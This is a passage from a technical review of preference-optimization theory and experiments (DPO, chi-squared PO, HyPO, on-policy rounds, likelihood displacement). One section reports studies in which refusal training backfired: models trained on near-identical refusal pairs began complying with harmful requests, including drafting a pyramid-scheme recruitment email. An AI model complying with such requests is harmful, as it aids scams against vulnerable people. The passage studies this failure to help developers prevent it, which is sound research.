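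The three-response example still works after this change too. Suppose the reference model writes the third response with probability $2^{-200}$ instead of never, and DPO raises it to 39% as before. The KL divergence is then about 54, so the penalty is about 5.4 reward points instead of infinity. The implicit reward of the third response is almost 14 points, which may be very wrong. But the response is so rare under the reference model that an error of this size adds less than $10^{-57}$ to the mean squared error, which is how the theorem measures the learned reward's accuracy.

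RLHF would make the same mistake only if its reward model overrated the third response by almost 14 points, and clipping the scores at 1 would prevent that. Online training also applies the penalty to the model's own samples, so the model would lose about 14 points each time it wrote the third response.

Still, the online guarantee is not strong in absolute terms. Song and colleagues note that a KL budget permits very large ratios for individual responses. Within a budget of 20, a policy can give a response a probability of one half even if the reference model gives it a probability roughly $e^{40}$ (about $10^{17}$) times smaller. They therefore have to assume that $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$ is reasonably small. The theory gives a reason to expect online training to be safer than DPO, but it doesn't establish that either is safe at realistic response lengths.

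### What shared features add

One reply is that a neural network can't set the probability of each response independently, because similar responses share features. $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ allows for every conceivable policy, but training can reach only those the network can represent.

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, build this into the definition of coverage. For any policy in the class, let $\Delta(x,y)$ be the difference between its log-probability for a response and that of the ideal policy, after centering both on their averages over the data. They require a constant $C$ such that, for every policy in the class,

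$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\Delta(x,y)^2\big]\;\le\;C\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathrm{data}}\big[\Delta(x,y)^2\big]$$

where both averages also run over prompts. A policy that nearly agrees with the ideal one on the data can't then disagree badly on the responses that the ideal policy would write.

To see how much weaker this condition is, suppose a model represents every response by two numbers, accuracy and politeness, and its log-probabilities depend on a weighted sum of the two. Preference pairs that vary in both respects determine both weights, which then fix the relative probability of every other response, including 200-token responses that nobody has written. $C$ can be small even where the ratio of probabilities is extremely large. Song and colleagues give a different example, in which shared features lead DPO to a best response missing from its data.

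This is close to version (b) of the immunity claim, with pretraining as the source of the features. However, Agarwal and colleagues assume that a suitable $C$ exists, and the theorem does not depend on where the features came from. It also brings response length back in. If training gets within $\eta$ of the lowest achievable loss, the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)\big]\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{c}}+\sqrt{\frac{C\eta}{c}}+\frac{e^{B}}{2}\cdot\frac{C\eta}{c}$$

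Here $c$ measures how sharply the loss rises as a policy departs from the ideal one, and $B$ is at least four times the largest absolute log-probability of any response. For the 200-token response above, $e^B$ is at least $2^{800}$. Agarwal and colleagues limit the log-probabilities for simplicity, and a sharper proof might avoid the factor $e^B$. As it stands, the bound is no more useful for long responses than the one with $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$.

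The loss function also affects $c$. DPO's logistic loss flattens out once the gap between two responses is large, so $c$ shrinks exponentially as $B$ grows. With a squared loss such as IPO's, $c$ stays constant. Agarwal and colleagues found that the squared loss did better in a summarization test, as the theory predicts.

Their framework can also accommodate version (c). Stopping training early limits how far the parameters can move, which they treat as a restriction to a smaller class of policies. The coverage condition then needs to hold only for that class. But the class must still contain the ideal policy, which is plausible if the model needs only small changes and doubtful if it has to learn something new.

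### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, so making a response a million times as likely adds only about $14\beta$ to the penalty each time the model writes it. The risk grows much faster, because a response that the reference model almost never writes is almost never in the data, and its learned reward is mostly a guess.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose penalizing the chi-squared divergence instead, which up to constants is the average of the ratio itself:

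$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

If a reward estimate has mean squared error $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's responses, its average error on the responses of $\pi$ is provably at most about $\sqrt{C^{\pi}\varepsilon}$. Penalizing $C^\pi$ therefore discourages the model from producing responses whose reward estimates are unreliable.

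One of their examples has four possible answers to a single prompt and a dataset of $n$ pairs. Two of the answers are so rare that, with $n=1{,}000$, there is about a 14% chance that neither appears in the data. One of the rare answers is excellent and the other is worthless, but the data then fit equally well if the two are swapped. Suppose the learner settles on the swapped version. At $\beta=0.05$, the formulas in the paper give these results:

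| Answer | Reference model | True reward | Learned reward | DPO | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, fair | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4% | 99% |
| Common, worthless | 49.9% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Rare, excellent | 0.05% | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Rare, worthless | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 96% | 0.5% |

DPO lowers the average true reward from 0.25 to 0.02, while the chi-squared penalty raises it to 0.50, although both use the same mistaken reward. Neither finds the excellent answer, and no method could do so reliably from these data. A larger $\beta$ would help DPO here, but Huang and colleagues construct a more elaborate case in which no value of $\beta$ works well.

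Chi-squared preference optimization ($\chi$PO) changes one line of DPO. It replaces $\log z$ with $z+\log z$, where $z$ is the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. Keeping the logarithm ensures that every probability stays above zero and that the derivation of DPO still works. $\chi$PO also clips very large differences between the two responses. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO has to make a response 22,000 times as likely to give it an implicit reward one point above that of an unchanged response. $\chi$PO needs a factor of only about 9, so the model can fit the same preference with a much smaller change.

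This gives $\chi$PO a stronger guarantee. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the reward of a comparison policy $\pi$, it needs a number of pairs proportional to $C^{\pi}/\varepsilon^2$, however poorly the data cover other policies. Since $C^\pi$ is 1 for the reference model, $\chi$PO also shouldn't end up much worse than that model, given enough pairs.

Long responses are still difficult. If a comparison policy makes each token of a 200-token response 2% more likely than the reference model does, the whole response becomes about 52 times more likely. At 20% per token, it becomes about $7\times10^{15}$ times more likely. Fixed data can support a slight, consistent improvement, which favors version (c), but larger changes soon require more preference pairs than it is possible to collect.

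Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge. The win rates are against a fixed baseline:

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | $\chi$PO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
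| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the first row, the usual setting for DPO, the difference is within the noise. In this test, $\chi$PO's advantage is that it tolerates long training and weak penalties, so a developer who tunes DPO carefully may gain little from switching.

The guarantee also depends on the Bradley-Terry model. Real judges can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no assignment of scores can reproduce. For preferences that may contain such cycles, Huang and colleagues construct two problems in which the data cover the best policy well. They prove that every algorithm stays a fixed distance from the solution on at least one of them, no matter how many pairs it receives.

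### Fresh samples without new labels

Song and colleagues propose another way to repair DPO. Their hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) keeps the ordinary DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples from the model being trained. These samples need no labels, and the method needs no reward model. In the three-response example, the model would soon sample the third response, and the penalty would push its probability back down.

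They tested HyPO on the same summarization task, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The KL figures matter for version (c) of the immunity claim. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so a divergence of 69 means the trained model made the average token of its own summaries at least 3.7 times as likely as the reference model did. For the smaller HyPO model, the factor is about 1.7. These models are small and old, but they did not stay close to their starting point, and DPO's built-in penalty did little to prevent this.

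For general chat, Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of chat instructions, from 26.0% to 28.4%, and HyPO raised it to 30.7%. On MT-Bench, which includes second turns of conversation, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. The chat version of HyPO also penalized long responses, so the KL penalty may not explain all of its advantage over DPO. Sampling made HyPO slower, with one pass over the data taking 18 hours, compared with 3 for DPO.

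HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO on summarization. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that their theory leaves out part of the benefit of online training, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better than DPO's implicit one. Another possible reason is that HyPO uses fresh samples only to measure how far the model has moved, not whether its new responses are good.

### How on-policy rounds improve coverage

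Labeling the fresh samples supplies that information. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* analyzes the simplest way to do this. In each round, the current model generates a batch of response pairs, a judge labels them, and DPO trains the model on that batch, keeping the original model as the reference. The theory assumes fixed features, log-probabilities that are linear in those features, and a judge that follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

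Let $r_k$ be the distance between the model's parameters and the ideal ones after $k$ rounds, and let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage of the ideal policy by any model within distance $r$ of it. With $n$ pairs per round, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the error bound after the next round is

$$r_{k+1}^2\approx\frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

A better model writes more informative pairs, which lead to a still better model. $C(r)$ is at most $e^{2r}$, and treating this limit as exact gives a feel for the speed. Suppose the model starts at distance 4 and each round has 745 pairs:

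| Round | Distance before | $C(r)$ | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2,981 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 55 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 1.7 | 0.048 |
| 4 | 0.048 | 1.1 | 0.038 |

If the starting model wrote all 2,980 pairs, the final distance would be about 1.0. Reaching 0.038 with pairs from that model would take about two million of them. The paper's lower bound for fixed pairs holds for every loss function, so a better loss function can't close the gap in the worst case.

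The first round is the weak point, because with batches of fewer than about 186 pairs, the model in this example would never get closer to the ideal one. On-policy rounds reduce the data needed for precision, but they still need adequate coverage at the start, where pretraining could make a real difference. The analysis suggests using large batches early, when coverage is poor, and in the last round, when the aim is precision, while batches in between can be smaller.

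Keeping the original model as the reference is important for this result. If each round used the latest model instead, three rounds would apply the reward three times. At $\beta=0.1$, one extra point of reward would then multiply a response's odds by $e^{30}$ instead of $e^{10}$. With enough rounds, the model would produce only its highest-scoring response. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* recommends resetting the reference to find the best response, whereas the aim here is to match a whole distribution.

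In the paper's summarization test with Pythia 1.4B, on-policy DPO improved over five rounds, while DPO with five passes over the first round's pairs leveled off early and then declined. Both runs began with pairs written by the starting model, so the difference came from continuing to train on those pairs after the model had changed.

The paper also shows that fixed data can provide much of this benefit if it is designed to. Its second algorithm runs for only two rounds, drawing half of each batch from the current model and half from a distribution computed before training. That distribution is built so that labels on its prompts and responses are informative about every direction in feature space, including those that the model's own responses rarely explore. The number of pairs needed then depends on the number of features instead of the starting model's coverage.

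The theorem doesn't cover training on the designed half alone, since the second round still needs new samples from the updated model. But it implies that on-policy data are not always the most informative, and that responses the model would never write can fill gaps its own samples leave. Computing the ideal design requires optimizing over the possible responses to every prompt, which is infeasible for a real language model. Existing preference datasets have no comparable guarantee of covering the right directions.

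## Why preferred responses can become less likely during training

Coverage theory does not rule out that training a pretrained model tends to lead to harmless policies. Likelihood displacement, in which preferred responses become less likely while the training loss improves, is a good test of this possibility. It is often harmless, but in some experiments it reversed the behavior that the training was supposed to strengthen.

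### How both responses can lose probability

Suppose training lowers the log-probability of a preferred response from −20 to −25 and that of a dispreferred response from −22 to −40. The preferred response is now about 150 times less likely, but the DPO loss at $\beta=0.1$ has improved from 0.69 to 0.24 because the gap between the two log-probabilities has grown from 2 to 15. The probability removed from both responses has gone to other responses, and the pair contains no information about those.

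A single gradient step shows when this happens. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in parameter space that raise each response fastest. DPO moves the parameters along $g_w-g_l$, so for a small step

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\propto\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle,\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\propto\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2$$

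The overlap $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ measures how much an update that raises one response also raises the other. Two answers to the same prompt usually share words and ideas, so making one less likely tends to make the other less likely too. If $\|g_w\|^2=1$, $\|g_l\|^2=2$ and the overlap is 1.2, the preferred response changes by −0.2 and the dispreferred one by −0.8, so the gap between them widens by 0.6 even though both fall.

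The formula is the same whoever wrote the responses, and if the reference model wrote them, some decline is unavoidable. Over a large sample of the reference model's own responses, the average change in log-probability is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, which is never positive. The preferred responses can therefore gain on average only if the dispreferred ones lose more. *From r to Q* considers a reference model whose outputs already have the same distribution as the preferred responses, which is the aim of fine-tuning on them first. The preferred responses must then lose probability on average. Song and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic because the reference model normally writes both responses in a pair. They look for an explanation in shared features instead.

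### Where shared features send the lost probability

Their example has three possible responses, each described by two features. The logit of a response, which is its score before the model converts scores into probabilities, is a weighted sum of its features. Both weights start at 1, so all three responses are equally likely. The data contain only the first two responses, and the second is the preferred one. Raising the second relative to the first means lowering the weight of the first feature and raising the weight of the second. After a shift of $[-1,1]$ in the weights, the probabilities are:

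| Response | Features | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (dispreferred) | [1, 0] | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Second (preferred) | [½, ½] | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Third (not in the data) | [0, 1] | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The model now ranks the pair correctly, but the preferred response has lost more than a quarter of its probability. More training lowers that probability further. After a shift of $[-3,3]$, the third response has 95% of the probability and the preferred one has less than 5%.

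Song and colleagues regard this as desirable, because the best response may be missing from the data and the shared features let DPO find it. (The reward weights printed in their paper, [10, 1], would make the first response the best, so the example works as they describe only if the weights are swapped.) Whether it is desirable depends on the third response. Suppose the two features are curtness and friendliness, and the prompt is a harmful request. The first response is a curt refusal, the second is a friendlier refusal, and the third is a friendly and complete answer. If a judge prefers the friendlier refusal, training on that preference teaches the model to comply.

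Their simulations show both outcomes. In one, 100 responses shared 16 features, the true reward was a weighted sum of those features, and 10,000 preference pairs covered only half of the responses. DPO and an online method both lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses and raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data. In the other, 500 responses had no features in common, and DPO raised the average probability of the responses outside the data regardless of their quality. The best response became more likely in the first simulation because the features that explained the preferences also determined the reward of unseen responses. Version (b) of the immunity claim requires pretraining to supply such features for every prompt that matters.

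Updates do spread this way in real models. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) measured how four kinds of response changed after one gradient step on a single preference pair. The preferred response became more likely, as did responses similar in meaning to it. The dispreferred response became less likely, and unrelated responses barely changed. The paper calls the effect on similar responses semantic spillover and suggests that it could cause displacement once many pairs interact.

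### One prompt and one-word answers

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and studied which responses become more likely instead. They call the displacement benign if those responses are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite.

Earlier explanations had pointed to small models, large datasets, long responses or the SFT stage. To rule these out, they trained on one prompt at a time, with answers of a single token. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say it. After a brief SFT stage, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one pair of tokens and repeated this for ten prompts, leaving out runs in which the loss rose at any step. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training:

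| Model | Preference | Probability of preferred token | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 99% → 77% | |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |

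Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" could therefore make it say "Yes". This happened when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings. When they had opposite meanings, the probability moved to other spellings of the right answer. In Llama, for instance, most of the probability that "Yes" lost went to lower-case versions of the word.

The reversals were also short-lived. After five steps, "Yes" had gained an average of 40 percentage points across all eight stable OLMo runs. By step 25, it was no longer among the top gainers, and lower-case "no" had gained 90 points. "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were no longer among Llama's top gainers by then either. After 100 steps, the preferred tokens had gained the most in these Gemma and Llama runs ("No" and "Sure", respectively), while OLMo's probability had moved mainly to other spellings of "No". This is only partly reassuring, because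 ordinary preference training passes over each pair once or a few times and may stop before the reversal ends.

Displacement also occurred without the SFT stage. After five steps of training Gemma's base model to prefer "No" over "Never", "Yes" was among the three tokens whose probability rose most in seven of ten runs. Replacing DPO with IPO gave similar results, although the drops in probability were often smaller.

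### How "No" can turn into "Yes"

A language model computes a vector $h$ from the text so far, called the hidden embedding, and stores a vector $W_z$ for every token $z$, called its unembedding. The token's logit is the inner product $\langle W_z,h\rangle$. For a single pair of one-token responses, Razin and colleagues show that the preferred token's log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

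$$\langle W_w-\bar W,\;W_w-W_l\rangle+(1-\pi_w+\pi_l)\,\|h\|^2$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the probabilities of the two tokens and $\bar W$ is the average unembedding, weighted by the model's probabilities. The second term comes from changes to the unembeddings and always helps the preferred token. Displacement has to come from the first term, which describes the change in $h$.

DPO moves $h$ along $W_w-W_l$. If the two tokens are similar, most of what they have in common cancels, and what remains may have little to do with the meaning of the preferred token. Suppose the first coordinate of each vector represents agreement and the second represents mildness:

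| Token | Unembedding | Inner product with $W_{\text{No}}-W_{\text{Never}}=(1,2)$ | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−2, 1) | 0 | 80% | 42% |
| Never | (−3, −1) | −5 | 5% | 0.2% |
| Yes | (2, 1) | 4 | 15% | 58% |

"No" is milder than "Never" and slightly less negative. Moving $h$ in that direction by half of $(1,2)$ leaves the logit of "No" unchanged but raises the logit of "Yes", which is both mild and positive. The numbers in this example are invented and leave out the helpful second term, but the geometry of real models is similar. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" has a component of length 0.16 along the direction of "No" and one of length 3.14 at right angles to it.

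This also addresses an earlier theory, the squeezing effect, in which lowering an unlikely token's probability mainly raises the probability of tokens that are already likely. That analysis kept $h$, the network's internal representation of the prompt, fixed. Razin and colleagues prove that with one pair and a fixed $h$, the preferred token can never lose probability, because only the term that raises its probability remains. Displacement in their setting therefore requires $h$ to change, as it does in any ordinary fine-tuning run.

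Training on one prompt can also make the preferred response to another less likely, even when their labels don't conflict. Suppose "No" is the preferred response to one prompt, and "Yes" is preferred over "Perhaps" for a second. If the model gives "Yes" more probability than "Perhaps" on the first prompt, training on the second pair lowers the probability of "No" on the first. The effect is proportional to the inner product of the two prompts' hidden embeddings, which was positive for all the prompts that Razin and colleagues checked in the Persona dataset, the source of the statements in these tests. The representations that let training on one prompt improve responses to many others also cause this interference.

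The theory treats every hidden embedding as a free parameter, which ignores the network that produces it. It also describes only the rate of change at a given moment and can't predict where a long training run will end.

### The CHES score

For longer responses, the theorem contains a sum over every pair of token positions in the two responses. The coefficients in this sum can be positive or negative, but on average more than 69% of them were positive across three models and two datasets. Setting them all to one gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

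$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w,y_l)=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

Here $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over all tokens of the preferred and dispreferred responses, respectively. The formula is the overlap condition for a gradient step, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A high score predicts that the preferred response will lose probability. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data and no training.

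To test the prediction, Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by their CHES scores and took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest. They trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B separately on each subset. For every model, the log-probability of the preferred responses fell more with higher-scoring subsets and rose with the lowest-scoring ones. AlpacaFarm, a dataset of human preferences, gave similar results. Two simpler measures failed to identify the harmful pairs. One was edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, and the other compared only the last hidden embedding of each response.

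CHES partly measures length. Over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so a longer dispreferred response adds more positive terms and raises the score. One of the lowest-scoring pairs matched a 508-token recipe for crab bisque with a 16-token reply without one. The test did not include difference in length as a predictor, so it doesn't show how much the embeddings add beyond length. For their safety experiment, Razin and colleagues divided the sums by the response lengths to remove this effect.

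None of these pairs were generated by the models being trained, yet their effect on the likelihood of the preferred responses ranged from a clear increase to a severe drop. Whether a dataset is off-policy is therefore a poor predictor of displacement. The similarity of the two responses in a pair matters more, and it depends on the model, so the same pair can score high for one model and low for another.

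### When training to refuse reduces refusals

The most serious case involves two instruction-tuned models that already refused most harmful requests. Razin and colleagues wanted to make them refuse more. They took 435 unsafe prompts from the benchmark SORRY-Bench, used 85% of them for training, and had each model write two responses to every prompt. A judge model classified each response as a refusal or not. Refusals beat non-refusals, and a reward model chose between two responses of the same kind. One pass of DPO had this effect on the share of training prompts that the models refused:

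| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out test prompts. The training had no competing aim such as helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and usefulness can't explain the drop.

The similarity between the paired responses may explain this. Because the models already refused most requests, both responses were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. One prompt was a request for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama's two responses both declined in one sentence and offered other help, in slightly different words. After training on such pairs, the model wrote the email. As with the preference for "No" over "Never", both responses refuse, and the label concerns only the wording.

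Razin and colleagues also trained each model only on pairs of two refusals, and then only on pairs of two non-refusals. Refusals fell in both cases, much as they did with the full dataset, so pairs of two refusals were not the only cause.

The experiment is a serious problem for version (c) of the immunity claim, which says that a model that starts close to good behavior needs little change and so runs little risk. Here the good starting point contributed to the damage, because a model that nearly always refuses will mostly produce pairs of near-identical refusals. Both models had broad pretraining and further training as assistants, and neither kind of training prevented the damage.

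But the models had written all the pairs in this experiment themselves, so it isn't evidence against off-policy data. SORRY-Bench also has off-policy "gold" responses, which various other models wrote and people labeled. Training on these caused neither displacement nor a fall in refusals. This doesn't show that other models' text is safer in general, because the gold runs differed in two other ways. Every pair contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal, and the learning rate was a fifth as high. The contrast within each pair probably mattered more than who wrote it, since the models' own pairs also worked once Razin and colleagues selected the ones with the most distinct responses.

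### Remedies and what they cost

For that selection, they kept the 5% of the models' own pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores and left the learning rate unchanged. The table shows the average change in the preferred responses' log-probability for each kind of training:

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all own pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
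| DPO with an SFT term, all own pairs | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the 5% of own pairs with the lowest scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose, more than with the SFT term |

Filtering raised refusals even though the preferred responses lost much of their probability. For Llama, a change of −27.7 in log-probability makes the average preferred response about $10^{12}$ times less likely. The lost probability must have gone largely to other refusals. Displacement alone is therefore a poor warning sign, and a developer has to check what the model writes in place of the preferred responses. Razin and colleagues say that displacement may often be benign in general instruction following, where DPO has a good record. They expect more harm in mathematics, where only a few responses are correct and almost any displacement moves probability to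 wrong ones.

Filtering discards most of the data. Keeping 5% of about 370 training pairs leaves only 18 or 19, and keeping more than 15% made refusals fall again. The filtered run was also much shorter, which may have helped keep refusals from falling. A developer who needs a preference dataset to teach many things can't discard 85% of it so easily, and Razin and colleagues leave open whether the filter helps with general instruction following.

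Adding an SFT term to the loss keeps all the data. The term rewards a higher log-probability for the preferred response, which adds a push along $g_w$ to each update. As the table shows, this reliably raises the log-probability of preferred responses, but it improved refusals less than filtering did. If both responses in a pair are refusals, the SFT term strengthens the wording of one, while the preference term still pushes against the other, even though it also refuses.

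Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, weaken the push against the dispreferred response instead. They multiply its implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-f\cdot s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

They prove that, compared with a DPO step, one step of this method changes the preferred response's log-probability by an amount proportional to $(1-f)\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$. It changes a smoothed measure of how well the model separates the pair by an amount proportional to $(1-f)\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big)$. A positive overlap makes the first change a gain, and the second is usually a loss. The earlier example, with squared gradient lengths of 1 and 2 and an overlap of 1.2, shows the trade-off for steps of equal size:

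| Update | Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.20 | −0.80 | +0.60 |
| With an SFT term of relative weight 0.3 | +0.10 | −0.44 | +0.54 |
| DPO-Shift with $f=0.75$ | +0.10 | −0.30 | +0.40 |

In this example, both remedies make the preferred response more likely instead of less likely, and by the same amount. DPO-Shift leaves a smaller gap between the preferred and rejected responses than the other remedy does, though this could reverse with other gradients.

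A fine-tuned Llama 3-8B had a positive overlap on 71.4% of UltraFeedback's test pairs, and weakening the push would have reduced the separation on 81.7%. A positive overlap causes displacement only if it exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, but these results show that interference between the two responses is common in a dataset that pools the output of many models. In some pairs, the two responses are almost identical. For example, the preferred answer to one reading question says that "Dan, the protagonist" got a coke out of the cooler, and the dispreferred answer leaves out only that he is the protagonist.

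Yang and colleagues recommend keeping $f$ close to 1, fixed or changing gradually during training. They report that their method beat DPO on MT-Bench and in a separate win-rate comparison, using Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B. Their theorem compares single steps from the same model, so it doesn't guarantee that preferred responses will gain probability over a whole run.

Researchers have kept proposing new remedies, which suggests that later pretrained models haven't made the problem disappear. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces the single training objective with two nested ones. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and it describes DPO as tending to push the probabilities of both responses toward zero. In *ACPO* (2026), which trains models on images and text, DPO briefly raised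 the implicit reward of preferred responses and then lowered it, with a marked decline after step 1,000. The paper's own method keeps that reward fairly steady and mostly changes the reward of the dispreferred response. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still used the refusal experiment as its example of displacement.

### Does the dispreferred response take over?

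Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, offer a different explanation. They calculate how sensitive the DPO loss is to the probability of each response and find that

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L/\partial\pi_l}{\partial\mathcal L/\partial\pi_w}=-\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}$$

If the preferred response is 1,000 times as likely as the dispreferred one, the DPO loss is 1,000 times as sensitive to a change in the dispreferred response's probability as to the same change in the preferred response's. This imbalance grows as training makes the dispreferred response rarer. Researchers have concluded that DPO gradually stops promoting good responses and only suppresses bad ones. The probabilities of both responses then fall because the responses share many tokens, and the lost probability spreads to responses not seen in training.

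The ratio is correct but explains less than it seems to, because a network doesn't adjust probabilities directly, and the imbalance disappears in terms of log-probabilities. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities, so its derivatives with respect to them are equal in size and opposite in sign, and both shrink as the gap grows. Yan and colleagues argue that reward models avoid the problem because the gradients of their two scores are balanced, but the gradients of DPO's two implicit rewards are balanced in the same way. Only the part of the explanation about shared tokens remains, and that is again the overlap between the two responses.

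In a simulation by Yan and colleagues, a small network chose among ten responses to each of four prompts. Four responses were preferred, four were dispreferred, and two never appeared in the data. The preferred responses became more likely at first, then less likely, while the unseen ones became more likely. To imitate off-policy data, Yan and colleagues lowered the starting probability of some responses from 0.12 to 0.02. The unseen responses gained least when both responses in each pair started at 0.12, as they would if the model had written them itself.

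*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also argues that distribution mismatch makes DPO's updates less reliable. It analyzes a highly simplified case in which responses lie along a line, with the model's most likely response at one point and the best response at another. DPO's weights on responses reach their extremes outside the interval between those points, sometimes far outside it. A dataset spread evenly over all responses would include many responses from that region, which would bias the update. This suggests why off-policy data could add to a problem that on-policy data also have.

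Yan and colleagues tested this on mathematics with two Baichuan2 models, of 13 and 33 billion parameters. For the on-policy pairs, the model wrote eight solutions to each problem and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. For the off-policy responses, they used the dataset's own solutions as the preferred ones and answers from a weaker model, Qwen1.5-7B, as the dispreferred ones. They also tried both mixtures. The last two columns give the share of answers that GPT-4 awarded full marks, averaged over two test sets:

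| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Model's own | Model's own | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Dataset's solution | Model's own | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Model's own | Qwen1.5-7B | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Dataset's solution | Qwen1.5-7B | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Training on the models' own pairs worked best at both sizes, and the dispreferred responses also lost probability most slowly in that condition. With fully off-policy pairs, the smaller model scored 5.4 points below its starting level, whereas the larger one improved by 2.1 points. This is consistent with pretraining protecting larger models better, but two models from one family can't establish a trend, and the mixed pairs gave the larger model no benefit. The conditions also differed in more than who wrote the responses, because comparing a dataset solution with a weak model's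 answer teaches a model something different from comparing the best and worst of eight of its own attempts.

Developers can reduce displacement by weakening the push against dispreferred responses, but only up to a point, because suppressing bad responses is part of what makes preference training work. In the same paper, Yan and colleagues trained the 33-billion-parameter model to write poems to strict formal rules, lowering $\beta$ for the dispreferred response while keeping it at 0.1 for the preferred one. Lowering it below about 0.08 did not consistently improve performance. They suggest that training then becomes too much like SFT and loses the benefit of comparing two responses.

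## Online and offline training compared on the same preferences

Likelihood displacement is one way training on fixed pairs can go wrong, but it doesn't show how much worse the finished model is. To measure that, researchers train the same starting model online and offline on the same preferences and compare the results. Online training has produced the better model in most of these comparisons, including recent ones, though researchers disagree about why.

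### A comparison at equal KL divergence

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran the most controlled of the early tests in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used four public sets of preference pairs: OpenAI's summaries, Anthropic's separate helpfulness and harmlessness sets, and side-by-side comparisons from Chat Arena. In place of human judges, they used an 11-billion-parameter model. They trained it on the original labels, had it relabel every pair, and treated its labels as ground truth for the rest of the experiment.

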